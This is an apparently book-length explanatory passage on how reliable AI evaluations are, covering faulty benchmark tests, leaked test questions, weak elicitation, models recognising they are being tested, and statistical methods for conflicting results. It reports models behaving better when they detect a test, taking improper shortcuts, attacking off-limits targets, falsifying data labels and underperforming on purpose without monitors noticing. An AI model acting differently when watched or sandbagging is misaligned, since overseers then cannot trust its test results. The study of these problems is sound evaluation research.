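For software and science tasks, evaluators usually rely on an answer key or automatic tests, which can also be wrong. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's older model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

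These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. The model had apparently recalled it from the software's release notes. Success on a broken task can therefore be evidence that the answers leaked into the training data.

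Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified to 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.8% of them, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. A language model generated the new tests, so some may be too strict.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests are one likely reason, since they were the most common fault in the 100 randomly chosen tasks that *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* examined.

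For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises, 148 of the 152 answers had been marked wrong because of a fault in the question, the answer key or the grader. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent form √6P/18.

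Correcting such faults raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 61.0% to 87.2% on a benchmark of condensed-matter physics, where the experts repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. Its score also rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, but that rise needs more careful interpretation. The experts reviewed only questions on which the model's every attempt had been marked wrong, and they dropped 86 of the set's 202 questions. The average number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 to 91, so the higher percentage came entirely from the smaller total.

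An answer key can be less accurate than the model under test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and asked for numerical answers to avoid needing an AI grader, which could have added its own errors. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong, but when the physicists checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these errors, Astra was right in every one of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50, so the original solutions contained more mistakes than Astra's answers did.

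Checking only the mismatches was reasonable for TheoPhysEval, because a model is unlikely to give the same wrong number as a faulty key. It would not work for software tests, where a lenient test passes many different wrong solutions. Evaluators can look for both faults by reviewing a random sample of all answers, including passes, and that sample would also supply the human labels PPI needs.

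## Errors that lean in one direction

Careless grading can raise or lower a model's score, but there are other common faults, each of which nearly always shifts it in a single direction. A poor scaffold or a small computing budget makes a model score below what it can do, and test questions that leaked into its training data make it score above. Averaging tests that err in the same direction does not remove the error, so evaluators need a different rule for combining them.

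### Weak elicitation and leaked questions

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a system to perform its best, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and the system's score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an extreme example. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a hacking benchmark. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

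More recent figures are smaller. For example, GPT-5's score shifted by up to 11% when Epoch AI changed the scaffold. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that extra training closed 25% to 39% of the gap between several open models and a stronger one on dangerous chemistry tasks, although some of that gain may be new knowledge rather than ability the models already had.

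Safeguards also widen the gap, because a model that refuses dangerous questions scores badly on them whatever it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without safeguards. It scored each model by multiplying its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its knowledge, as tested on harmless ones. The difference in scores grew with model size in both families. With this measure, the same drop in willingness lowers the score more for a more knowledgeable model.

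Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, has the opposite effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on a small open model. A version whose extra training included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for one with a similar amount of clean training. A third version reached 61.2% without any leak, but needed 80 times as many clean examples.

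Leaks also occur in published models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from each benchmark, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that they had not been shown. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the coding tasks in HumanEval along with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average score across the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

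Marking every leaked question wrong is a harsh correction. It cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, but that drop only reflects the share of tasks that had leaked, about 96%. The model could probably have solved many of them without the leak. But the researchers counted a leak only if the model reproduced the question and answer almost word for word, so they may have missed others.

The same researchers also ran two newer models on 89 familiar coding tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the altered tasks and Kimi-K3.1-Pro 15.8 points lower. The drop could mean that the models had memorised solutions to the familiar tasks, or that the altered tasks are harder.

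Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, addressed the problem of difficulty with positive controls, which are systems known to have the fault in question. They compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases, then subtracted the difference that a clean model showed. In models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, the leak added an average of 19 percentage points. In two models trained only on the legitimate training questions, they found no effect.

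Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. The median effect was zero and the largest was 16 points. Ranking the models by their paraphrase scores instead of their original scores barely changed the order. This is compatible with ERNIE's fall from first to last, because a leak changes a ranking only if some models benefit from it much more than others.

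### Why the highest score can beat the average

Suppose three teams test the same model on equivalent sets of tasks, and it scores 40%, 55% and 62%. Suppose also that no questions leaked, that the tests are long enough for sampling error to be negligible, and that the teams differ only in how well they elicited the model's ability. Each score is then the true value minus a gap that cannot be negative:

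φᵢ = θ − gᵢ, where gᵢ ≥ 0

A simple assumption is that the gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with average m. Small gaps are then the most common, and the probability density of a gap g is (1/m)e^(−g/m). Multiplying the densities for n scores with average φ̄ gives the likelihood of a given θ:

likelihood = (1/mⁿ) × e^(−n(θ − φ̄)/m) if θ is at least as high as the highest score, and 0 otherwise

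The exponential term shrinks as θ grows, so the likelihood is greatest at the smallest θ consistent with the scores, which is the highest score. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore 62%, whereas the average of the three scores is 52%.

If every value of θ is equally plausible beforehand, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. It starts at the highest score and falls off exponentially, with an average of

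posterior mean = highest score + m/n

With an average gap of 10 points, the posterior mean is 62 + 10/3, or about 65%, and there is a 95% probability that the true value is below 72%. The two lower scores affect this result only by raising n, so the estimate would be the same if the weakest team had reported 10% instead of 40%.

An evaluator could instead add the average gap of 10 points to the average score and keep the Gaussian formula. That gives 62%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 74%. The estimate is reasonable, but about half of the interval lies below a score the model has already achieved.

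Evaluators rarely know the average gap, m. If they treat every doubling of m as equally plausible beforehand, they have to estimate both m and θ from the three scores, and the 95% upper limit rises from 72% to about 85%. The lower scores now matter, because widely scattered results suggest that large gaps are common.

Sampling error also weakens the rule, because the highest of several noisy scores is often the one that chance raised the most. If each score in the example has a standard error of 4 points and m is again 10, the posterior mean drops from 65% to about 63%, and there is a 40% chance that the true value is below 62%. Economists use models with both kinds of error, called stochastic frontier models, to estimate how far companies fall short of their best possible output.

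### What one leaked test does

The highest-score rule fails badly if a leak has inflated the highest score. Suppose the model scores 90% on a fourth test whose questions leaked. The plain average rises from 52% to 62%. The posterior from the one-sided model has a minimum of 90% and a mean of 92.5%, regardless of the scores on the other three tests.

A leak this large is easy to notice. If the model's true value were 90% or more, the three tests without leaks would have underestimated it by at least 50, 35 and 28 points. If the average gap is 10 points, three gaps that large have a probability of about 1 in 80,000, so the evaluators should suspect the fourth test.

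Smaller leaks can go unnoticed. If a leak accounted for 19 points of the 62% in the original example, the average in Xiao and Cheng's controls, the score without the leak would be 43%. The highest score would then be 55%, and the estimate would be 58% instead of 65%. Yet the scores of 40%, 55% and 62% don't look suspicious. Evaluators should therefore look for leaks before relying on the highest score, for example by testing the model on newly written questions.

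Whether a leak or a weak scaffold does more damage depends on the decision. When a company tests for a dangerous skill, a leak may cause a false alarm, while a weak scaffold may hide a real danger. For a customer who wants to buy a capable model, a leak is usually worse.

### Systems that recognise a test

Some errors depend on the very property that evaluators want to measure. A more capable model is often better at recognising a test, and it may behave differently when it does. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a is the share of test runs in which the system recognises the test, then

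measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − a) × rate when unaware + a × rate when aware

Suppose an older system misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and recognises 20% of tests, while a newer one misbehaves 12% of the time and recognises 60%. If both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test and otherwise act as they do in real use, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8% for the older system and 4.8% for the newer one. The newer system looks safer even though it misbehaves more often in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

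In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that found an effect of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's rate was therefore 23 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's without the sentence and 46 points lower with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single artificial task.

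Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares tests in which a model reasons about being tested to contaminated ones, and notes that a model may act carelessly because it believes nothing is at stake. In 60 of 499 runs of AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked off-limits outside targets. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet determine how much this influenced its actions.

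The table shows how often recent evaluations found that models recognized they were being tested. The figures for GPT models come from OpenAI's system card and count only recognition that the model voiced in its reasoning. The figures for Claude models are Anthropic's, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). They count audit transcripts in which a judge found internal signs of test recognition and connected them to a concrete choice, so they include recognition that the model never mentioned.

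| Evaluation | Model | Share with recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Same | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's automated behavioural audit | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
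| Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Same | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The measures are not comparable, but within each evaluation the newest model has the highest rate. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given this recognition and the short time Apollo had for testing. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, according to a system card that Ivanov quotes.

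*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models extremely rarely said they were being tested when given badly specified tasks to see whether they would exploit them. It treats the count as a lower bound because models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for that caution. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts better than chance, using the models' internal activity.

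Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that said they recognised a test often behaved more safely. It also cites experiments in which adding such remarks to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests without estimating the size or even the direction of the effect on its behaviour.

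A rough upper limit on the distortion comes from assuming that a system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that the tests it fails to recognise are otherwise typical. Its rate of misbehaviour when unaware is then the measured rate divided by 1 − a, where a is the share of tests it recognises. With a at 41%, this multiplies the measured rate by 1.7. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, so the corrected rate would be about 0.3% instead of 0.17%. Voiced recognition at these levels therefore cannot distort the measured rate much. But if a model silently recognised 95% of tests, the multiplier would be 20.

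OpenAI ran a similar check on its coding simulation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all 54,218 tasks, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model voiced recognition. Voiced recognition therefore does not explain Astra's better result, although silent recognition still could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

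### Whether an evaluation can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that capability evaluations can establish only lower bounds. A system that completes a task can clearly do it, but when a system fails, evaluators cannot tell whether a better scaffold, more training or a different way of using it would have led to success, because they have no principled way to show that they have elicited all its abilities. A system that lacks one part of a dangerous skill may also pick up that part from information in its prompt. And evaluators may never think to test the skill that turns out to matter.

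Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. In this case evaluators need to know only what people could get the system to do, so they only have to be better at elicitation than any likely attacker. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training, or by training the system for the dangerous task, as long as attackers cannot steal the model and do the same. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, especially against governments. They also think the approach fails for skills beyond human ability, since nobody has examples to train on, and for a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that people cannot elicit.

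Positive controls can strengthen the case for an upper bound. Evaluators can apply the same elicitation methods to systems whose true ability they already know and measure how far the scores fall short. In the example with three scores, not knowing the average gap raised the 95% upper limit from 72% to about 85%. If the evaluators had also tested 20 control systems and found an average gap of 10 points, the limit would fall back to about 73%.

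Controls can also show a method's blind spots. Xiao and Cheng's method missed all eight models whose training had included the paraphrased questions, because those models found the paraphrases at least as easy as the originals. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed the leak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a control for evaluation awareness, a model with a built-in marker of when it recognises a test.

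But this kind of upper limit assumes that the new system resembles the controls. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. If a new system did this without instruction and the controls did not, its gap could be far larger than theirs. The limit also depends on the assumed distribution of gaps. If gaps are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 points, a gap of at least 66 points has a probability of about 1 in 700, yet GPT-4 Turbo gained that much from a better scaffold on its first attempt.

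So the evidence supports a bound that holds with a stated probability for attackers with stated resources, but not a guarantee about everything a system could do. The bound is useful only if evaluators say in advance what result would exceed it. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it, and doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies faced a similar problem in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

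## Heavy-tailed errors and results that conflict

Taking the highest score makes sense when every error is in the same direction. But evaluators often know only that two results conflict, not which is wrong or in which direction. Suppose two evaluations of the same ability in the same model give estimates of 0 and 6, each with a standard error of 1. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model above 5.

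Inverse-variance weighting gives 3 with a standard error of 0.71, the same as if both evaluations had returned 3. The 95% interval, 1.6 to 4.4, excludes both results, and the calculated probability that the ability exceeds 5 is 0.2%. But if the errors were independent and Gaussian with the stated standard errors, two results would differ this much only about once in 45,000 pairs. It is far more likely that at least one standard error omits a source of error. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, call the missing part "dark uncertainty" because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

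### Widening the error bars

The most common repair is almost a century old, according to Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*. The physicist Raymond Birge proposed multiplying every standard error by the same factor, now known as the Birge ratio:

R = √( Σ[(φᵢ − θ̂)²/σᵢ²] / (n − 1) )

Here φᵢ is one of n results, σᵢ is its standard error and θ̂ is the inverse-variance average. R is close to 1 when the results scatter about as much as their standard errors predict. In the example, each result lies three standard errors from the average, so R is √(9 + 9), or 4.2. The combined standard error rises from 0.71 to 3.0, but the estimate stays at 3.

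Medical researchers usually prefer a random-effects model, which is a hierarchical model for published results instead of individual answers:

φᵢ = θ + λᵢ + εᵢ, where λᵢ ~ N(0, τ²) and εᵢ ~ N(0, σᵢ²)

The new term λᵢ is an offset peculiar to evaluation i, such as the effect of its scaffold. Each result gets a weight of 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates τ from the scatter of the results:

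τ² = [Σwᵢ(φᵢ − θ̂)² − (n − 1)] / [Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ], with wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²

If this is negative, τ is set to zero and the model reduces to inverse-variance weighting. In the example, τ² is (18 − 1)/(2 − 1), or 17. Each result has a total variance of 18, so their average has a variance of 9 and a standard error of 3.0, the same as with the Birge ratio.

The methods agree here only because the standard errors are equal. Suppose instead that the standard errors were 0.5 for the result of 0 and 2 for the result of 6. Birge's method would give 0.4 with a standard error of 1.4, because it gives the more precise result 16 times the weight. The random-effects model would give 2.7 with a standard error of 3.0. Its estimate of the typical offset is about 4, large enough relative to both standard errors that the results get similar weights.

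Birge's method is reasonable if every standard error is too small by the same factor, which could happen if all the evaluators treated similarly grouped questions as independent. A random-effects model suits systematic errors that differ between evaluations, such as the effects of different scaffolds, and is the safer choice when evaluators are unsure which case applies. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) describes simulations in which the random-effects model's 95% intervals had about the right coverage even when Birge's model was true. When the random-effects model was true, Birge's intervals missed the true value more than half the time.

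Both methods work poorly with few results. Merkatas and colleagues applied Birge's approach to 16 measurements of Newton's gravitational constant, and even then the 95% interval for the factor ran from 2.2 to 4.6. A Bayesian version that allows for this uncertainty requires at least four results. For random-effects models, Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, warn that a handful of studies gives only a very uncertain estimate of τ. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one. For two results the multiplier is 12.71, as *Effects of physical activity-centered programs on mental health in adolescents* notes when combining two trials. The 95% interval in the example then runs from −35 to 41, instead of −3 to 9. The wide interval is justified, because two conflicting results contain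 very little information about how much evaluations differ in general. An evaluator can do better by taking τ from other data, such as experiments that run many models in several harnesses.

### Allowing for one result to be badly wrong

A wider interval around 3 may still be misleading. If one evaluation is sound and the other is broken, the ability is probably near 0 or near 6, and 3 is one of the less likely values. Gaussian models can't represent this, because they always make two moderately large errors more probable than one very large error and one small one.

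The Student-t distribution makes large errors more common. If the stated standard error sets its scale, the density of a result φ is proportional to

[1 + (φ − θ)²/(νσ²)]^(−(ν + 1)/2)

The number ν, called the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. When ν is very large, the distribution is practically Gaussian. When ν is 2, about 4% of errors exceed five standard errors, compared with 6 in 10 million for a Gaussian.

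If every ability is equally plausible beforehand, multiplying the densities for the two results gives the posterior. For results of 0 and 6, it has peaks at

θ = 3 ± √(9 − ν)

provided that ν is below 9. With ν = 2, the peaks are at about 0.4 and 5.6, and the value halfway between them is less than half as probable as either peak. If the results had been only 2 apart, the same calculation would have given a single peak at their average. The Student-t model therefore averages results that roughly agree and stops averaging them when they conflict.

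A third result can resolve the conflict between the first two. Suppose another evaluation, also with a standard error of 1, returns 1. The plain average of 0, 1 and 6 is 2.3, but the Student-t posterior has a single peak at 0.8. If the outlying result had been 60 instead of 6, the plain average would be 20 and the peak would be at 0.5. Hayashi (2020) explains in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* that results that agree gain credibility as a group, and credits Dawid with showing in 1973 how a heavy-tailed model automatically ignores an outlier.

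Trassinelli and Maxton reach a similar model by treating each stated standard error as a lower limit on the true one. They tested it on the measurements of the gravitational constant available in 1998, which included a very precise one from Germany's national metrology institute that was about 50 standard errors from the accepted value. Inverse-variance weighting gave 6.6827 with a standard error of 0.0003 (in the usual units). Scaling by the Birge ratio raised the standard error to 0.0063 but did not change the estimate. Trassinelli and Maxton's method gave 6.6736 with a standard error of 0.0008, which is compatible with the value physicists accept today. It took eight years to trace the German error to a plausible but false assumption about one component. The drawback of their method is that it roughly doubled the standard error when they tried it on simulated results that agreed.

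A contamination model expresses the suspicion of a broken test more directly. Suppose that 90% of evaluations are sound, with the stated standard error, and 10% are broken, with errors ten times as large:

density of the error = 0.9 × N(0, σ²) + 0.1 × N(0, (10σ)²)

Before seeing any results, the evaluators would give an 81% probability that both evaluations are sound, 18% that exactly one is broken and 1% that both are. Bayes' rule weights each probability by how likely a gap of 6 would be in that case. After seeing the gap, they would give a 0.5% probability that both evaluations are sound, 95% that exactly one is broken and 4% that both are.

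| Model of the errors | Estimate | Probability that the ability exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, stated standard errors | 3, standard error 0.71 | 0.2% |
| Birge ratio | 3, standard error 3.0 | 25% |
| Random effects (DerSimonian–Laird) | 3, standard error 3.0 | 25% |
| Student-t with ν = 2 | Peaks at 0.4 and 5.6 | 30% |
| Contamination | Peaks near 0 and 6 | 41% |

The decision about safeguards depends far more on whether the developer abandons the stated standard errors than on which alternative it chooses, since risks of 25% and 41% would probably lead to the same precautions.

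When the posterior has two peaks, a single average is a poor summary. Trassinelli and Maxton found this with measurements of the proton's radius, and they advise using the whole distribution. The two peaks also suggest finding out which evaluation is broken. Suppose the evaluators inspect both tests and conclude that the one that returned 6 has a 30% chance of being broken, while the one that returned 0 still has a 10% chance. The odds that the 0 is the sound result are then (0.9 × 0.3)/(0.7 × 0.1), or about 4 to 1.

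### How often measurements miss badly

The choice of ν should depend on how common large errors are, and older sciences have long records of such errors. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) analysed about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the combined standard error, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The results in the example differ by 4.2 on this measure.

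| Field | Pairs more than 3 apart | Pairs more than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% |
| Gaussian errors, for comparison | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

A conflict as large as the one in the example therefore occurs in 2% to 7% of pairs in medicine. Student-t distributions fit the differences far better than Gaussian distributions did, with ν ranging from 1.6 for comparisons between laboratories to 3.3 for medicine.

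Some of these errors were plain mistakes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. But Bailey argues that carelessness, old data and publication bias cannot explain the general pattern. If errors were Gaussian, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false result of five standard errors that they published. If every scientist understated the standard error by the same factor, the differences would follow a wider bell curve, without heavy tails.

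His explanation is that scientists look for hidden errors by changing the conditions and checking whether the result changes. They can make only a few truly independent checks, so some errors survive, and these vary greatly in size. A mixture of Gaussian errors of very different sizes can produce a Student-t distribution with few degrees of freedom.

The best case in Bailey's data was a set of physical standards, such as length and mass, measured by six leading national laboratories that share methods and often compare results. ν was about 10 for these measurements but about 2 for chemical measurements by the same laboratories. Bailey also warns that laboratories with shared methods can agree and all be wrong, so past agreement sets only a lower limit on how heavy the tails are.

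Earlier studies of physical constants reached similar conclusions. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists consistently understated their errors, much as people in psychology experiments are overconfident in their guesses. In seven series of 14 to 40 estimates, between 7% and 57% fell outside 98% intervals, compared with the expected 2%. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, complained that a laboratory's stated error was a poor guide to its real error.

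No one appears to have done a comparable study of AI evaluations, collecting independent measurements of the same ability and comparing their differences with the stated standard errors. In the closest direct check, Ho and colleagues examined the gaps between actual benchmark scores and the scores their capability index predicted. One standard test did not reject a Gaussian distribution for these gaps (p ≈ 0.81), but three others did. The gaps combine measurement error with real differences between models' strengths, and a non-Gaussian distribution need not have heavy tails.

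Other work on AI and tail shapes concerns quantities other than evaluation error. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) rejects a Gaussian shape for scores on all 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, but it examined variation across models, which depends mostly on how good the models are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) concerns the severity of models' own mistakes. Tails are also easy to misestimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) identifies three causes of false findings: small samples, limits on the possible scores, and choosing where the tail begins after looking at the data.

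Benchmark scores are bounded, but their errors can still be many times the standard error. A benchmark with 10,000 questions may have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a faulty setup that lowers the model's score by 20 points produces an error of 50 standard errors. The effects of scaffolds and broken answer keys show that large errors occur, but people tend to report the striking cases, so it is hard to tell how common they are. For now, a ν of 2 to 4, borrowed from other sciences, is a reasonable starting assumption. AI evaluations may have even heavier tails, because Bailey expects the heaviest tails in measurements at the frontier, where methods keep changing.

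### Why extreme scores deserve extra suspicion

Evaluators often pick out the highest of many scores, for example to decide which of a hundred models needs closer study. The highest scores tend to include favourable errors. If ability and error are both Gaussian and independent, evaluators can correct for this with the shrinkage used in partial pooling, which moves every score the same fraction of the way back to the average. When ability and error have equal standard deviations, the expected ability is halfway between the average and the score, however extreme the score is.

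Heavy-tailed errors change this. The table uses a Gaussian distribution for abilities, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For errors, it uses either a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 or a Student-t distribution with ν = 2 and scale 1.

| Score | Expected ability, Gaussian errors | Expected ability, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
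| 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

With Student-t errors, a score of 10 is weaker evidence of high ability than a score of 3. An ability near 10 is practically impossible under these assumptions, while an error near 10 is only rare, so the score almost certainly reflects a broken test. As scores become more extreme, the expected ability returns toward 0, the average before testing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that the average ability of all systems scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, under three conditions:

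- The error is independent of ability.
- The error is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Student-t errors satisfy this.
- Ability has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(ability > t)/P(error > t) must approach zero as t grows.

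They also prove an opposite result. If ability has no upper limit, and the error is independent of ability and has a tail that shrinks fast enough, as a Gaussian tail does, then expected ability grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found the distributions of scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also doubt that error is independent of ability in practice, and show that dependence can cause the same failure without heavy tails. In one of their examples, error is Gaussian for systems near the average and zero for all others. Only systems near the average can then get a very high score by luck, so the expected ability behind an extreme score again returns to the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selection can do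 even more harm, since with some heavy-tailed errors the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal.

For AI evaluations, the assumption that ability has lighter tails than error may be the hardest to justify. New models sometimes make large jumps in ability, and if large jumps are more common than large errors, an extreme score is more likely to be real. An evaluator who assumes that ability is Gaussian would dismiss a real breakthrough as a test error. Where a sudden jump is plausible, the distribution assumed for ability should have heavy tails too.

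Retesting helps to distinguish a breakthrough from a faulty test. If the second evaluation's errors are independent and average zero, its expected score equals the system's expected ability. Under the assumptions in the table, a system that scored 6 should average 3 on the retest if errors are Gaussian, but 0.5 if they follow the Student-t distribution. If the retest score is 0, recreating the original conflict, the expected ability becomes 2 with Gaussian errors and 0.3 with Student-t errors. If abilities are heavy-tailed as well, an ability of 6 remains a serious possibility, and the evaluators need a third test, again with a different setup.

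## Evaluations that share the same errors

A third evaluation can settle a conflict between two others only if its errors are unrelated to theirs. In the example with results of 0, 1 and 6, the Student-t model put the ability near 0.8 because the results of 0 and 1 were close together. But if those two evaluations used the same weak scaffold, both results could be too low for the same reason, and 6 could be right. Shared errors also make a set of results look more precise than it is.

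### How many independent results a set is worth

Suppose that n evaluations of the same ability each have an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

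As with a single score, dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The mean of k independent results would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number:

effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The rule for grouped questions also applies to whole evaluations. Ten results with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent results. As the number of results grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so results with this correlation never count as more than 2 independent ones.

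| Correlation | 3 results | 10 results | 100 results | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence for correlated sources with Gaussian errors and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, called the result surprising because an extra correlated expert usually adds very little.

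The limit exists because each evaluation's error combines a part shared by all the evaluations, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that evaluation, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the specific part. The shared part shifts all the results equally, so it doesn't add to their scatter. When ρ is 0.5, the variance among the results is on average half what their standard errors predict. An evaluator who judged the errors by the scatter, as Birge's method and random-effects models do, would not detect the shared error and might even think the standard errors were too large.

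### Correlated errors among language models

Researchers have measured these correlations for language models that answer questions, grade answers or make forecasts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more errors in common even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

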